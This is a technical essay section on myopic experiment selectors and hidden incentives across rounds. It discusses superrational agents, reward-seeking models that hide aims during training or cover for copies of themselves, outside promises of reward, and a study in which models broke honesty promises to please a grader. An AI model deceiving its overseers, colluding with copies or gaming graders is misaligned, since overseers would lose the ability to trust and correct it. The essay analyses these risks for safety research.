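Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated the problem in very small environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own later inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

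One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so cooperating gives a higher discounted return at any discount factor above 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of zero should defect every time, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

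Agents trained by a standard method with a discount factor of zero passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Each learner still counted only its current reward, yet large populations often ended up cooperating. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate and does well from it, and short intervals create more chances for that learner to be copied.

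A second test gave the same result for prediction. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. A guess above 0.5 for one of them removed all the variation from the other at the next step. That added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but made the next prediction easier. Ordinary learners kept their guesses near zero, while large populations often learned to guess above 0.5.

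The enzyme laboratory could run into this without any machine learning in its outer loop. Design X is again worth 1.0 bit in each round, while design Y is worth 0.6 bits now and 3.0 in the next round because of its instrument. Suppose the laboratory tries two versions of its selector, both with $\gamma = 0$. One forecasts accurately and returns X. The other overestimates Y by half a bit, scores it at 1.1 and returns Y. After two rounds the accurate version has gained 2.0 bits and the mistaken one 3.6, so a laboratory that keeps whichever version gained more will keep the mistaken one. Later copies of it will keep acquiring equipment, although nobody wrote an incentive to do so and no part of the system considers later rounds.

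Choosing among versions can bring back incentives across rounds in a plain argmax, provided the versions differ in their predictors or usefulness functions. The effect is probably weak when people choose the version. Picking the best of eight provides at most three bits of selection, and the laboratory can keep only tendencies that some version already has. A mild bias toward equipment could easily turn up by chance among eight versions, but a five-round plan to win over the reviewers could not. Automated tuning across hundreds of trained generators would apply stronger selection to a wider range of tendencies.

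LawZero's rule of consequence invariance forbids this kind of selection for the predictor, but not for a selector built on top of it.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares it with its rivals. A laboratory could do something similar by moving its selectors between benches every round, so that when one selector secures an instrument, another gets to use it. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although populations of ten with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

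It did not work in a simulated news service, where each article shown raised a reader's interest in its topic and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more drift than ordinary ones of equal accuracy. Below 60% they caused less, so only fairly strong learners exploited the incentive.

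### A score learned from the selector's own history

Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was selecting on a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it tends to be receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation.

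To check this explanation, they ran Q-learning, which has no outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random exploration. With a discount factor of zero, this is an argmax over a learned one-step score. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

The table of rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose that a share $m$ of the recorded steps repeats the previous move, for both moves alike. The average recorded rewards are then

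$$\text{defect: } \tfrac12(1-m) - \tfrac12 m = \tfrac12 - m \qquad\quad \text{cooperate: } -(1-m) = m - 1$$

Cooperation has the higher average reward once $m$ exceeds three-quarters. The learner does not plan ahead, but its estimate of the reward for cooperating includes rewards that earlier cooperation produced.

The learner made this error because it never observed its own previous move. If it had kept separate estimates for each row of the table, defection would have come out half a point ahead in both. An experiment selector normally has a record $h$ of earlier designs, which prevents this error. The error could return if the record omits something that lasts from round to round. Suppose one protocol leaves the instrument freshly calibrated, and the laboratory estimates each protocol's worth from its average past results without recording the instrument's state. If the laboratory tends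 to run the same protocol several times in a row, that protocol will often start with an instrument calibrated by its own previous run, which will raise its estimated worth.

The Scientist AI pipeline is less exposed to this error because its information gain estimator learns from simulated outcomes, not from averages of what followed earlier choices. But a predictor generates those simulations, and if it treated such a correlation as an effect of the protocol, the estimator would learn the same error.

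### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

A trained generator raises another difficulty, because a myopic training signal can teach a model to plan. Suppose a reviewer rates every proposed design for how much it will help the laboratory in the long run, and the trainer rewards the generator for that rating alone. Write $M(s,a)$ for the rating of action $a$ in situation $s$. Whatever the ratings are, an ordinary agent that cares about the future would value its actions in exactly the same way if its reward were

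$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. At a discount factor of 0.9, an accurate reviewer would rate X at 1.9 and Y at 3.3. The formula then gives $1.9 - 0.9 \times 1.0 = 1.0$ for X and $3.3 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.6$ for Y, which are their first-round values. Myopic training on the ratings and ordinary training on those values favour the same designs. Forecasting later rounds helps a model find these designs under either method, so training can reinforce the forecasting in both.

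People who favour myopic training generally accept that it may not produce myopic reasoning. They defend it because they think an overseer's mistakes do less harm under it. A slightly wrong reward for results can make seizing resources the best policy, but a slightly wrong approval signal rarely will, because the overseer would have to look at the seizure and approve of it. Critics answer that an overseer can judge the first step of a long plan only by forecasting the rest. An overseer who forecasts well enough to supervise difficult work may also be swayed by any persuasion in the later steps. Defenders propose keeping the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by giving it AI assistance. That condition seems reasonable for an assistant whose work people understand, but it is hard to meet for a system meant to propose experiments that people would not have thought of.

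The argument is much weaker if the reward is the expected information gain of one experiment. That reward does not include an estimate of what happens in later rounds, so planning for them would not help a generator predict it. The generator might still plan for later rounds for some other reason, and the reward might not discourage this.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, an essay from March 2026, examines this possibility for reward-seekers, meaning models that pursue reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward-seeker pursues only the reward that reinforces its present actions, while a beyond-episode one also pursues reward for other copies of itself. For near-future reward-seekers, the essay gives 55% to the on-episode kind, 20% to models that openly pursue reward beyond the episode, and 25% to models that hide this aim during training so that training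 does not remove it. These are one group's rough judgements about systems that do not yet exist.

By the essay's reasoning, a model may take "itself" to mean every copy that shares its weights, because text on the internet usually refers to an AI system by a single name. Training corrects this only if helping another copy lowers the reward in the current episode, which doesn't happen when episodes never affect one another. One proposed safety method, for instance, requires a model to report honestly in one episode what it did in another. A model that covered up for its other episode would score badly, so training would discourage the cover-up.

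Developers may also unintentionally select for models that want reward beyond the episode. Such a model has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. An on-episode reward-seeker has nothing to gain from being released, so it may misbehave openly in tests, and its developers will discard it. This is again selection on long-run results, but here the candidates can work out what the laboratory is selecting for.

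### The button

A model can also care only about the present round and still act to benefit later ones, because of how it reasons about its own decision. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that gains 1 point now if it presses a button but loses 10 points in the next episode. A myopic agent should press the button. The essay treats an agent that refrains as a simple model of deception, since a deceptive agent also accepts less reward now to get more later.

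Suppose the agent believes that the agents in all episodes reason alike. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, so it gets $1 - 10 = -9$. If it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained too, so it gets 0. Refraining is therefore better by 9 points in the current episode alone. Treating one's own choice as settling the choices of others who reason the same way is called superrationality.

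The agent does not need to be certain of the likeness. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and $q_0$ the probability that it pressed if this agent refrains. Refraining is better when

$$10\,(q_1 - q_0) > 1$$

so a difference of more than ten percentage points is enough. The Q-learner came to cooperate through a similar correlation, without any reasoning about its predecessors. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, would press the button. Its predecessor has already acted, and nothing it does now can change that.

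In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent at a step later than 1,000. An agent that knew it was at step 5 would press it. An agent that gives probability $p$ to being past step 1,000 expects $1 - 10p$ from pressing, so it refrains once $p$ exceeds 10%. Its objective is as short-sighted as before, but it doesn't know which step it is at. A generator could be similarly unsure whether it is in training or in use. It might then behave well in training in case it is in use, or behave well in use in case it is in training.

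The essay also describes an agent with two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point. The second takes 1 point from the agent and gives the previous episode's agent 10. An agent that takes its existence as given should press the first. But if it suspects that it is a simulation, run by its predecessor to decide whether to allow a successor, it may press the second to improve its chances of existing.

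*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests designing agents with a "dumb decision theory" that ignores all such considerations. These agents would always defect against copies of themselves, never doubt which step they were at and never turn themselves into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets most of these conditions but not the last, because an agent using it can often expect to do better by changing how its future self decides. A reader of the essay objected that never doubting one's position is a very particular belief to instil, since an agent could be quite sure that it is in a simulation. The reader also expected this to be about as hard as aligning the system.

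Ordinary training works against some of this reasoning. Each time an agent refrains, it gets one point less than it would by pressing in the same situation, so a method that reinforces individual actions should teach it to press. Another comment on the essay makes this point about reward-seeking models and adds that selection between whole policies, as in population-based training, might favour collusion instead. The commenter is more worried about agents that are unsure of their position, because such an agent may act the same way in training as one that is sure, and training would then have nothing to correct.

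### Distant incentives

If a model can respond to doubts about where it is, people outside the laboratory may be able to exploit those doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this question in a February 2026 essay, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* Suppose some future group credibly promises to recreate today's models and reward those that helped it. A model that wanted reward only for its present action could still have a reason to help, because the promised reward would be for that action, however late it came. If the model would lose 0.4 points now by helping and the promised reward was worth 100 points, it would need to think the promise had only a 0.4% chance of being kept. BoMAI's designers considered a related problem, an agent that identifies its reward with whatever a memory cell eventually holds.

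Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) includes such remote incentives among the ways outsiders might manipulate a model without breaking into the project that runs it. It suggests that developers should prefer models that respond only to incentives the developers administer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that models with an even narrower aim, the reinforcement of a single action, might be less likely to take over than models that pursue reward over a whole episode. But a narrower aim doesn't obviously protect against remote incentives, since an outsider can promise a reward for one action as easily as for many.

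There is some evidence that current training makes models sensitive to what they believe about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents describing the conflicting preferences of two authorities, one of them the grader, and measured how far the models' behaviour followed the grader's preferences. Across the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, with no safety training, models increasingly sided with the grader on several tasks. Late in the run, they broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader valued finishing the task more than honesty.

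The experiment changed only beliefs, so it supports the idea that beliefs about who gives the reward can change a trained model's behavior. But the grader was an ordinary one, and a model that defers to its grader may well ignore a stranger's promise about the distant future. The results also don't show why a model wants to please its grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a July 2026 list that accompanied the paper, highlights models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later. Such a model would have a cross-round incentive in the full sense, and during training it might be hard to tell from one that wanted the reward itself.

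### Where an explicit argmax has no room for this

The last step of a plain selector, the argmax, can't do any of this reasoning. In the button example, it receives a score of 1 for pressing and 0 for refraining, so it returns pressing. It has no beliefs about its predecessors or about which step it is at, and it can't bargain. If the score is a fixed formula and the code compares every design, superrationality and distant incentives can affect the choice only through the scores.

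Incentives across rounds could come back through the predictor. If the record omits the predecessor's move, the predictor may treat the present choice as evidence of that move and forecast a loss of 10 if the selector presses. The expected reward for pressing then falls to −9, and a selector that simply takes the argmax doesn't press, just as a superrational agent wouldn't. The laboratory can prevent this by including the earlier move in the record, or by asking the predictor what would happen if someone set the choice from outside. A predictor with its own aims would be a more serious problem, because it could bias its probabilities in favour of designs that served those aims. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent the predictor from having such aims.

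A learned score weakens the reply further. The selector still makes a simple comparison at the end, but the scores now come from a network whose errors may favour designs that help in later rounds, as the Q-learner's estimates did. Distant incentives would matter only if the network reasoned about who might reward it. That seems unlikely for a small information gain estimator, but less unlikely for a large language model asked to grade proposals.

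The reply largely stops applying when the generator is learned, because the network itself chooses the design. Even if it was trained only on one-round rewards, the generator may have picked up habits or aims that reach further. If it is a language model that reads free-text notes from earlier rounds, those notes also let one round influence the next. Redwood Research warns that a single copy of a model could adopt an ambitious goal by chance and pass it on to others through shared memory.

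A laboratory can recover part of the protection by having the generator propose a list of designs and using an explicit argmax over a fixed score to choose one. This limits what the generator can do, but the argmax can return only designs on the list. If the generator leaves out X and offers Y with fifteen weaker designs, even a perfectly myopic argmax returns Y.

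## How much search a single choice can contain

A selector with a discount factor of zero ignores later rounds, but it still has to pick one design from everything available now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure that kind of selection in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, find the share that rank at least as high as the outcome achieved, and take the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. An outcome in the top half is worth 1 bit, and one in the top millionth is worth about 20. The essay extends the measure to plans ranked by expected utility, and the selector's score gives the same kind of ranking for designs:

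$$\text{search pressure}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of designs in } \mathcal{X}}{\text{number that score at least } s(x)}$$

Picking the best of $n$ designs contains $\log_2 n$ bits of search, because only one of them scores that high (ties aside). The Ibis0 selector had 16 experiments to choose from, so its first choice contained 4 bits. A full argmax over the $20^{20}$ enzyme variants contains $\log_2 20^{20}$, or about 86 bits.

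A selector that can't compare every variant might draw a million at random and return the best one. Language model researchers call this best-of-$n$ sampling. They usually measure it by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability of each result after selection with its probability before, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. The usual formula, in natural logarithms, is

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

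To derive it, let $u$ be the share of designs that score below a given one. For a single random draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, it has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ under that density is $\ln n + (n-1)\times(-1/n)$. With $n = 10^6$ this is $13.82 - 1.00 = 12.82$, and dividing by $\ln 2$ gives about 18.5 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. With two equally likely designs, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as the selector makes more draws. The formula is accurate when the same design is unlikely to come up twice. For a million draws from the enzyme variants, with each variant equally likely, the paper's bound puts the error at about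 $2 \times 10^{-14}$. A trained generator that keeps proposing the same few variants would get much less from a million draws, although its training has already done some of the selecting.

The discount factor $\gamma$ appears in neither formula, since the best of a million is one in a million under any ranking.

### The size of the space and the search achieved

An early reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure depends mostly on the size of the problem space and ignores the number of trials. The objection is fair if someone quotes the size of a space as though a selector had searched all of it. The 86 bits for the enzyme are a maximum. A selector that returns the best of a million random variants reaches about 20 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many variants.

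Structure in the problem can greatly reduce the number of forecasts a search needs. If each position in the protein contributed separately to its heat tolerance, the selector could try 20 amino acids at each of 20 positions and find the best variant, the full 86 bits of selection, with about 400 forecasts. Positions in real proteins affect one another, so this method usually misses the best variant, but it shows that the number of forecasts can be a poor measure of selection. An imperfect optimiser that reaches the top billionth of the space has achieved 30 bits of selection, whatever method it used.

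The measure also depends only on rank, so a large number of bits matters only if the designs differ in ways that affect the world. If nearly all the variants are about equally active, the best of $10^{26}$ may be barely better than a typical one. Another reader gave fair roulette as an example, where no amount of intelligence improves the result.

### A long plan as one choice

The definition of a selector allows a design to contain more than one action. Suppose a laboratory protocol has ten steps with 1,000 options at each. There are $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ such protocols, so picking the best one amounts to about 100 bits of selection. If the score is the information gained from the whole protocol, one argmax over protocols returns the same sequence as a ten-step planner that fixes its steps in advance.

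In the enzyme laboratory's choice between designs X and Y, a myopic selector that chooses one experiment at a time returns X, although Y secures the better instrument. If the laboratory lets it return protocols of two experiments, the one that starts with Y scores 3.6 bits and the one that starts with X scores 2.0, so the selector acquires the instrument. Its discount factor is still zero, but the benefit of the instrument now falls within the round.

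Statisticians call a fixed list of experiments a batch. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) describes batch design as a search over the joint space of all the experiments and notes the weakness that early results cannot change later experiments. Even so, a batch captures part of the benefit of planning. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) proves that the value of the best batch is a lower bound on the value of the best adaptive plan, and uses batches to approximate lookahead.

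A protocol can avoid this weakness by branching, with instructions such as "if the protein unfolds at 60 degrees, run the loop test next". With two possible results per experiment, a ten-step protocol needs one instruction for the first step, two for the second and so on up to 512 for the tenth, for a total of 1,023. With 1,000 options for each instruction, there are $10^{3069}$ branching protocols, and picking the best amounts to about 10,200 bits of selection. That figure overstates the effect on any one run, since the laboratory carries out only ten of the instructions. But the best branching protocol does exactly as well as the best ten-step planner, because it contains the planner's response to every possible series of results.

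Nobody could list that many protocols, but researchers can train a neural network to act as one. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) trains the network before the experiment starts. During the experiment, the network takes in the results so far and returns the next design within milliseconds. If a selector returned such a network as its design, its objective would be myopic, because it would count only the current round, but that round would contain the whole adaptive experiment. *MD-BED* (2026), a paper on experiments with several designers, calls the same optimisation non-myopic because it treats each measurement as a separate round.

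Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a step limits this freedom. In their paper on MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. By this definition, a ten-step branching protocol is ten steps, even if the selector's code treats it as one. They also suspect that branching makes a plan harder for people to evaluate than a single step of similar length.

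### Scores that look far ahead

A selector that considers no later steps can still use a score that covers many years. Suppose recycling plants will use the laboratory's enzyme to break down plastic. The predictor forecasts that variant A will process 100 tonnes in its first year and then fail, and that variant B will process 40 tonnes a year for ten years. A selector that scores first-year output picks A, while one that scores ten-year output picks B, by 400 tonnes to 100. The discount factor is zero in both cases, because the plastic B processes in year ten counts towards the current round's score. The laboratory doesn't have to wait ten years for that score, since the predictor forecasts all ten years of output before anyone makes the enzyme.

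A score like this also favours designs that stay in use. If the plants would normally replace B after two years, its expected output is 80 tonnes, but a version too costly to replace would score 400. The selector would therefore have an incentive to choose a design that people find hard to remove, even though it would have no incentive to preserve itself.

MONA deliberately uses far-sighted scores, which come from an overseer's approval. The overseer approves a plan only if they can see why it would help, whereas a predictor's forecast gives a high score to any plan that is predicted to work. Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which the overseer relies on a prediction market. In their loan experiment, traders might notice that a summary secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without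 knowing why it would succeed. Similarly, a selector that predicts better than its users may favor an experiment for reasons they can't see.

### Why designers enlarge the step

Safety aside, designers have good reasons to want larger steps. In 1955, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed greedy selection by expected information gain. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) notes that a selector following this rule never chooses a modest gain now for a larger one later.

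Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give a small example of the problem. Two people each flip a fair coin, and the question is whether the flips match. The uncertainty starts at 1 bit and stays there after looking at either coin alone, because the other coin is still equally likely to match or differ. Looking at both reduces it to zero. The first look therefore gains 0 bits and the second gains 1, so a greedy selector would choose another test over the first look even if that test offered only 0.01 bits. A designer who notices this can make "look at both coins" a single design, which scores 1 bit, and the selector will then choose it immediately.

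Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, found the same pattern in four small simulated environments where the next outcome can depend on all earlier actions. The task was to choose actions that would distinguish two models of the environment. In all four, every possible first action had an expected information gain of exactly zero, so a greedy selector's first choice depended only on how it broke ties. In one environment, a slot-machine problem, the models differed only after two different arms were pulled in a particular order. Greedy selection never found this sequence, but a search over whole sequences did. In a maze, greedy selection either always or never produced useful data, depending on the order the code listed the actions in.

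Random exploration did about as well as designed experiments in these four environments because the useful sequences were short. In a corridor of adjustable length, the chance of finding the right sequence at random roughly halved with each added step, to about 1 in 256 at eight steps. A search that looked ahead fewer steps than the corridor's length found nothing.

### How much greedy selection loses

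The coins are an extreme case. Krause and Guestrin prove that greedy selection obtains at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the information in the best set of the same size, if the measurements are independent once the unknown quantities are fixed. Noisy thermometers in different rooms satisfy this condition if their errors are unrelated. The coins violate it because, once you know whether they match, you can work out one from the other.

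The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each measurement adds less as others accumulate. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that diminishing returns can fail when the score measures how much decisions improve instead of how much information is gained, since it may take several observations to change a decision.

Greedy selection can be guaranteed to remove a large share of the uncertainty and still leave much more than the best set of measurements would. If the error starts at 1, the best set might reduce it almost to zero while greedy selection reduces it to 0.5. Greedy selection has then achieved about half of the possible reduction but left many times more error. In *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, Mussmann (2026) proves that, for linear regression, greedy selection leaves at most $h + 1.58$ times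 as much error as the best set. Here $h$ measures how much the most informative single observation would add to what the statistician already knows. Mussmann also constructs cases in which greedy selection leaves $(1+h)/5$ times as much error as the best set, which is about 200 times as much when $h$ is 1,000.

Experiments show a similarly wide range. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, designed a task called CUBE-NM in which some measurements reveal nothing about the answer but show which other measurements will be useful. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, turned it into a diagnosis problem with 32 diseases and 25 tests. One test reveals which eight of the others work but gives no information about the disease. They trained one small language model to maximise the information from its next test and another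 to maximise the information from its next two. After one test, the two-step model identified the disease in 3.1% of cases and the one-step model in 5.2%. After five tests, the two-step model identified it in 75.0% and the one-step model in 30.2%. These figures come from one training run per model.

The advantage was much smaller when the team trained models to play Twenty Questions about animals. Over three questions, the two-step model gained about 0.017 bits more per question than the one-step model. For comparison, a one-step model gained about 0.48 bits per question over whole games. Players can ask almost anything in Twenty Questions, so a good question is usually available immediately, and a preparatory one is seldom worth asking.

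The loss also depends on how many measurements the budget allows. On CUBE-NM, *BRiG-AFA* (2026) found that planning ahead raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with two measurements but by only 0.75 with eight. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures revealed to the system piece by piece, planning raised accuracy from 39.6% to 49.8% with four pieces. However, *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) reports that greedy selection performs well on many real-world datasets. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) argues that the loss is small when a system learns a user's preferences with five questions. It predicts a larger loss with tighter budgets, but did not test a planner.

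Some of the apparent benefit of lookahead may come from avoiding approximation errors. Rainforth and colleagues report that networks like the one in *Deep Adaptive Design* choose significantly better experiments than traditional greedy methods, which approximate their updated beliefs after each result. They attribute the improvement partly to planning and partly to avoiding the errors in those approximations.

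According to the tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), looking even two steps ahead is often computationally intractable, but it may help a lot when a laboratory can afford very few experiments. Laboratories with costly experiments therefore have the most to gain from putting more into each step. They could treat each protocol as a single design and still accurately call their selector myopic.

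### What a small step does limit

A myopic objective does reduce the total search if the laboratory keeps the step small. With $k$ options per step and $T$ steps, a planner chooses among $k^T$ fixed plans, while a myopic selector chooses among $k$ options at a time. For 1,000 options and ten steps, the planner chooses among $10^{30}$ plans, and the myopic selector makes ten separate choices from 1,000 options. The premise that search pressure does not depend on the number of rounds in the objective therefore holds only for the search within a round.

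Ten choices of 10 bits each add up to 100 bits, the same as one choice among all the plans, but the myopic selector uses each 10 bits to favour a high score in that round and none to favour steps that work well together. It ends up with the same plan as the planner if the steps don't affect one another. Otherwise, it can miss combinations whose parts look useless alone, as it does with the coins. Ignoring how steps work together also protects against multi-step reward hacking, so a designer who enlarges the step to recover the lost information gives up some of that protection.

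A myopic objective can even increase the search within a step if computing power is limited. Suppose a selector can compute a million forecasts. A two-step planner might consider 1,000 first designs with 1,000 follow-ups each, so it applies at most 10 bits of selection to the first design. A myopic selector could use all million forecasts on first designs and apply up to 20 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step safely smaller than one in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They warn that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and nobody knows how small the step would have to be. The number of actions in a step is a poor measure of its size, because choosing one enzyme can involve 86 bits of selection, almost as much as choosing a ten-step protocol with 1,000 options at every step.

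## What strong search does to the chosen design

Scores contain errors, leave things out, and can depend on whether anyone stops the experiment. Stronger search can magnify the effects of all three, even in a single round. An 86-bit choice of enzyme is therefore not necessarily a good one unless the score measures exactly what the laboratory wants.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $s_i$ be the score of design $i$ and $v_i$ its true value. Let $i^*$ be the design with the highest score and $j$ the design with the highest true value. Then

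$$s_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\geq\; s_{i^*} - v_j \;\geq\; s_j - v_j$$

The left inequality holds because no design is worth more than $j$, and the right one holds because no design scores higher than $i^*$. The errors don't affect which design is $j$, so the last term averages zero. The chosen design's score error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever change the choice.

When three options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54 standard deviations. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction raised the average overestimate for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

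A selector may compare a million designs. Suppose that each design's true value $V$ and score error $E$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution. The score $S = V + E$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of a million standard normal draws averages 4.86, so the best score averages $4.86 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 6.9$. Value and error contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so given a score of 6.9, each of them averages half of it:

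$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = 6.9] = \mathbb{E}[E \mid S = 6.9] \approx 3.4$$

The laboratory expects a design worth 6.9 and gets one worth 3.4. That is still much better than a random choice, which would average zero, but worse than the 4.86 it would have got with an error-free score. More search keeps helping, since the highest-scoring of a trillion designs would score about 10 and be worth about 5.

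If the error and the value have different spreads, the share of the winning score that comes from value becomes $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2)$. Doubling the standard deviation of the error raises the best score to 10.9 and lowers the value of the chosen design to 2.2.

Errors that depend on the value can do more damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to a covariance $c$ between value and error. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) With $a$ for the variance of the value and $b$ for that of the error, the real share of a very high score is

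$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

This is negative when $c$ is below $-a$. For example, suppose $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, so worse designs tend to have more positive errors. The highest score among a million designs is again 6.9, but the true value of that design averages −1.7, which is worse than a random choice, and searching more designs lowers this average further.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which treats each estimate as noisy evidence and pulls it towards what was plausible beforehand. In the example with equal spreads, this halves every score. The laboratory then gets the 3.4 it expects, but the argmax returns the same design as before. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar enzymes and 2 for exotic ones. A familiar enzyme with a score of 4 is then worth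 3.2 on average, and an exotic one with a score of 8 is worth only 1.6.

A predictor with the right probabilities would already have made this correction, and the design it scored highest would not, on average, do worse than its score. As Ben-Haim notes, it is hard to know where to get those probabilities. They have to be right for the unusual designs that reach the top of the ranking, and the predictor may have seen little data on designs like these.

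People often miss the curse even when they know the field. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, sampled 55 recent papers from *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler. All but two used a fitted model to estimate the benefit of decisions based on such a model, a method that inflates the estimates.

### Errors with heavy tails

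Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one, and a single draw can be far larger than all the others. Suppose the predictor is usually about right, but one design in $x^2$ has a score error larger than $x$. The largest error among a million designs will then be around 1,000. True values still range from about −5 to 5, so they have almost no influence on which design wins. The selector returns whichever design the predictor overrates most, and that design's true value averages about zero. A search over ten designs would do better, because errors and true values would be similar in size.

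Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavy compared with the value's, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + E \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

so designs with extremely high scores are no better on average than random ones. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the same expectation grows without bound.

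Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks trained to score the output of language models. The larger model's scores for 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normal. A search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. Those results suggest light-tailed errors, but they warn that future scores may behave differently and that errors probably do depend on value.

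Such dependence can matter more than the weight of the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large, heavy-tailed errors tend to go with low values. Selecting for very high scores then drives the value to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the tail is lighter.

### Designs that exploit a learned model

Engineers see these effects when they search for designs with a surrogate, a model trained on past results and used in place of the real test. In offline model-based optimization, they fit the surrogate to a fixed set of tested designs, then search for the design with the highest predicted score without running new tests. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a 2025 review by Kim, Gu and colleagues, warns that the search may exploit the surrogate's errors in regions without data. This is hard to avoid because the best designs usually lie outside the data. *On the Learnability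 of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, measured the problem on three tasks where they knew the true value of every design. Two tasks involved choosing settings for a machine learning method, with 1,152 and 576 combinations. The third used a public table of 15,625 neural network architectures and their accuracies. In each trial they drew $N$ random candidates, selected the one a surrogate rated highest, and counted a failure if the surrogate had overrated it by more than a set tolerance.

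On the architecture task, a simple linear surrogate failed 95% of the time with 100 candidates and every time with 1,000. By contrast, the failure rate of random forests and nearest-neighbour models on the first task fell to zero as the number of candidates grew. These models overrated up to a third of random candidates, but their errors did not affect the designs at the top of the ranking.

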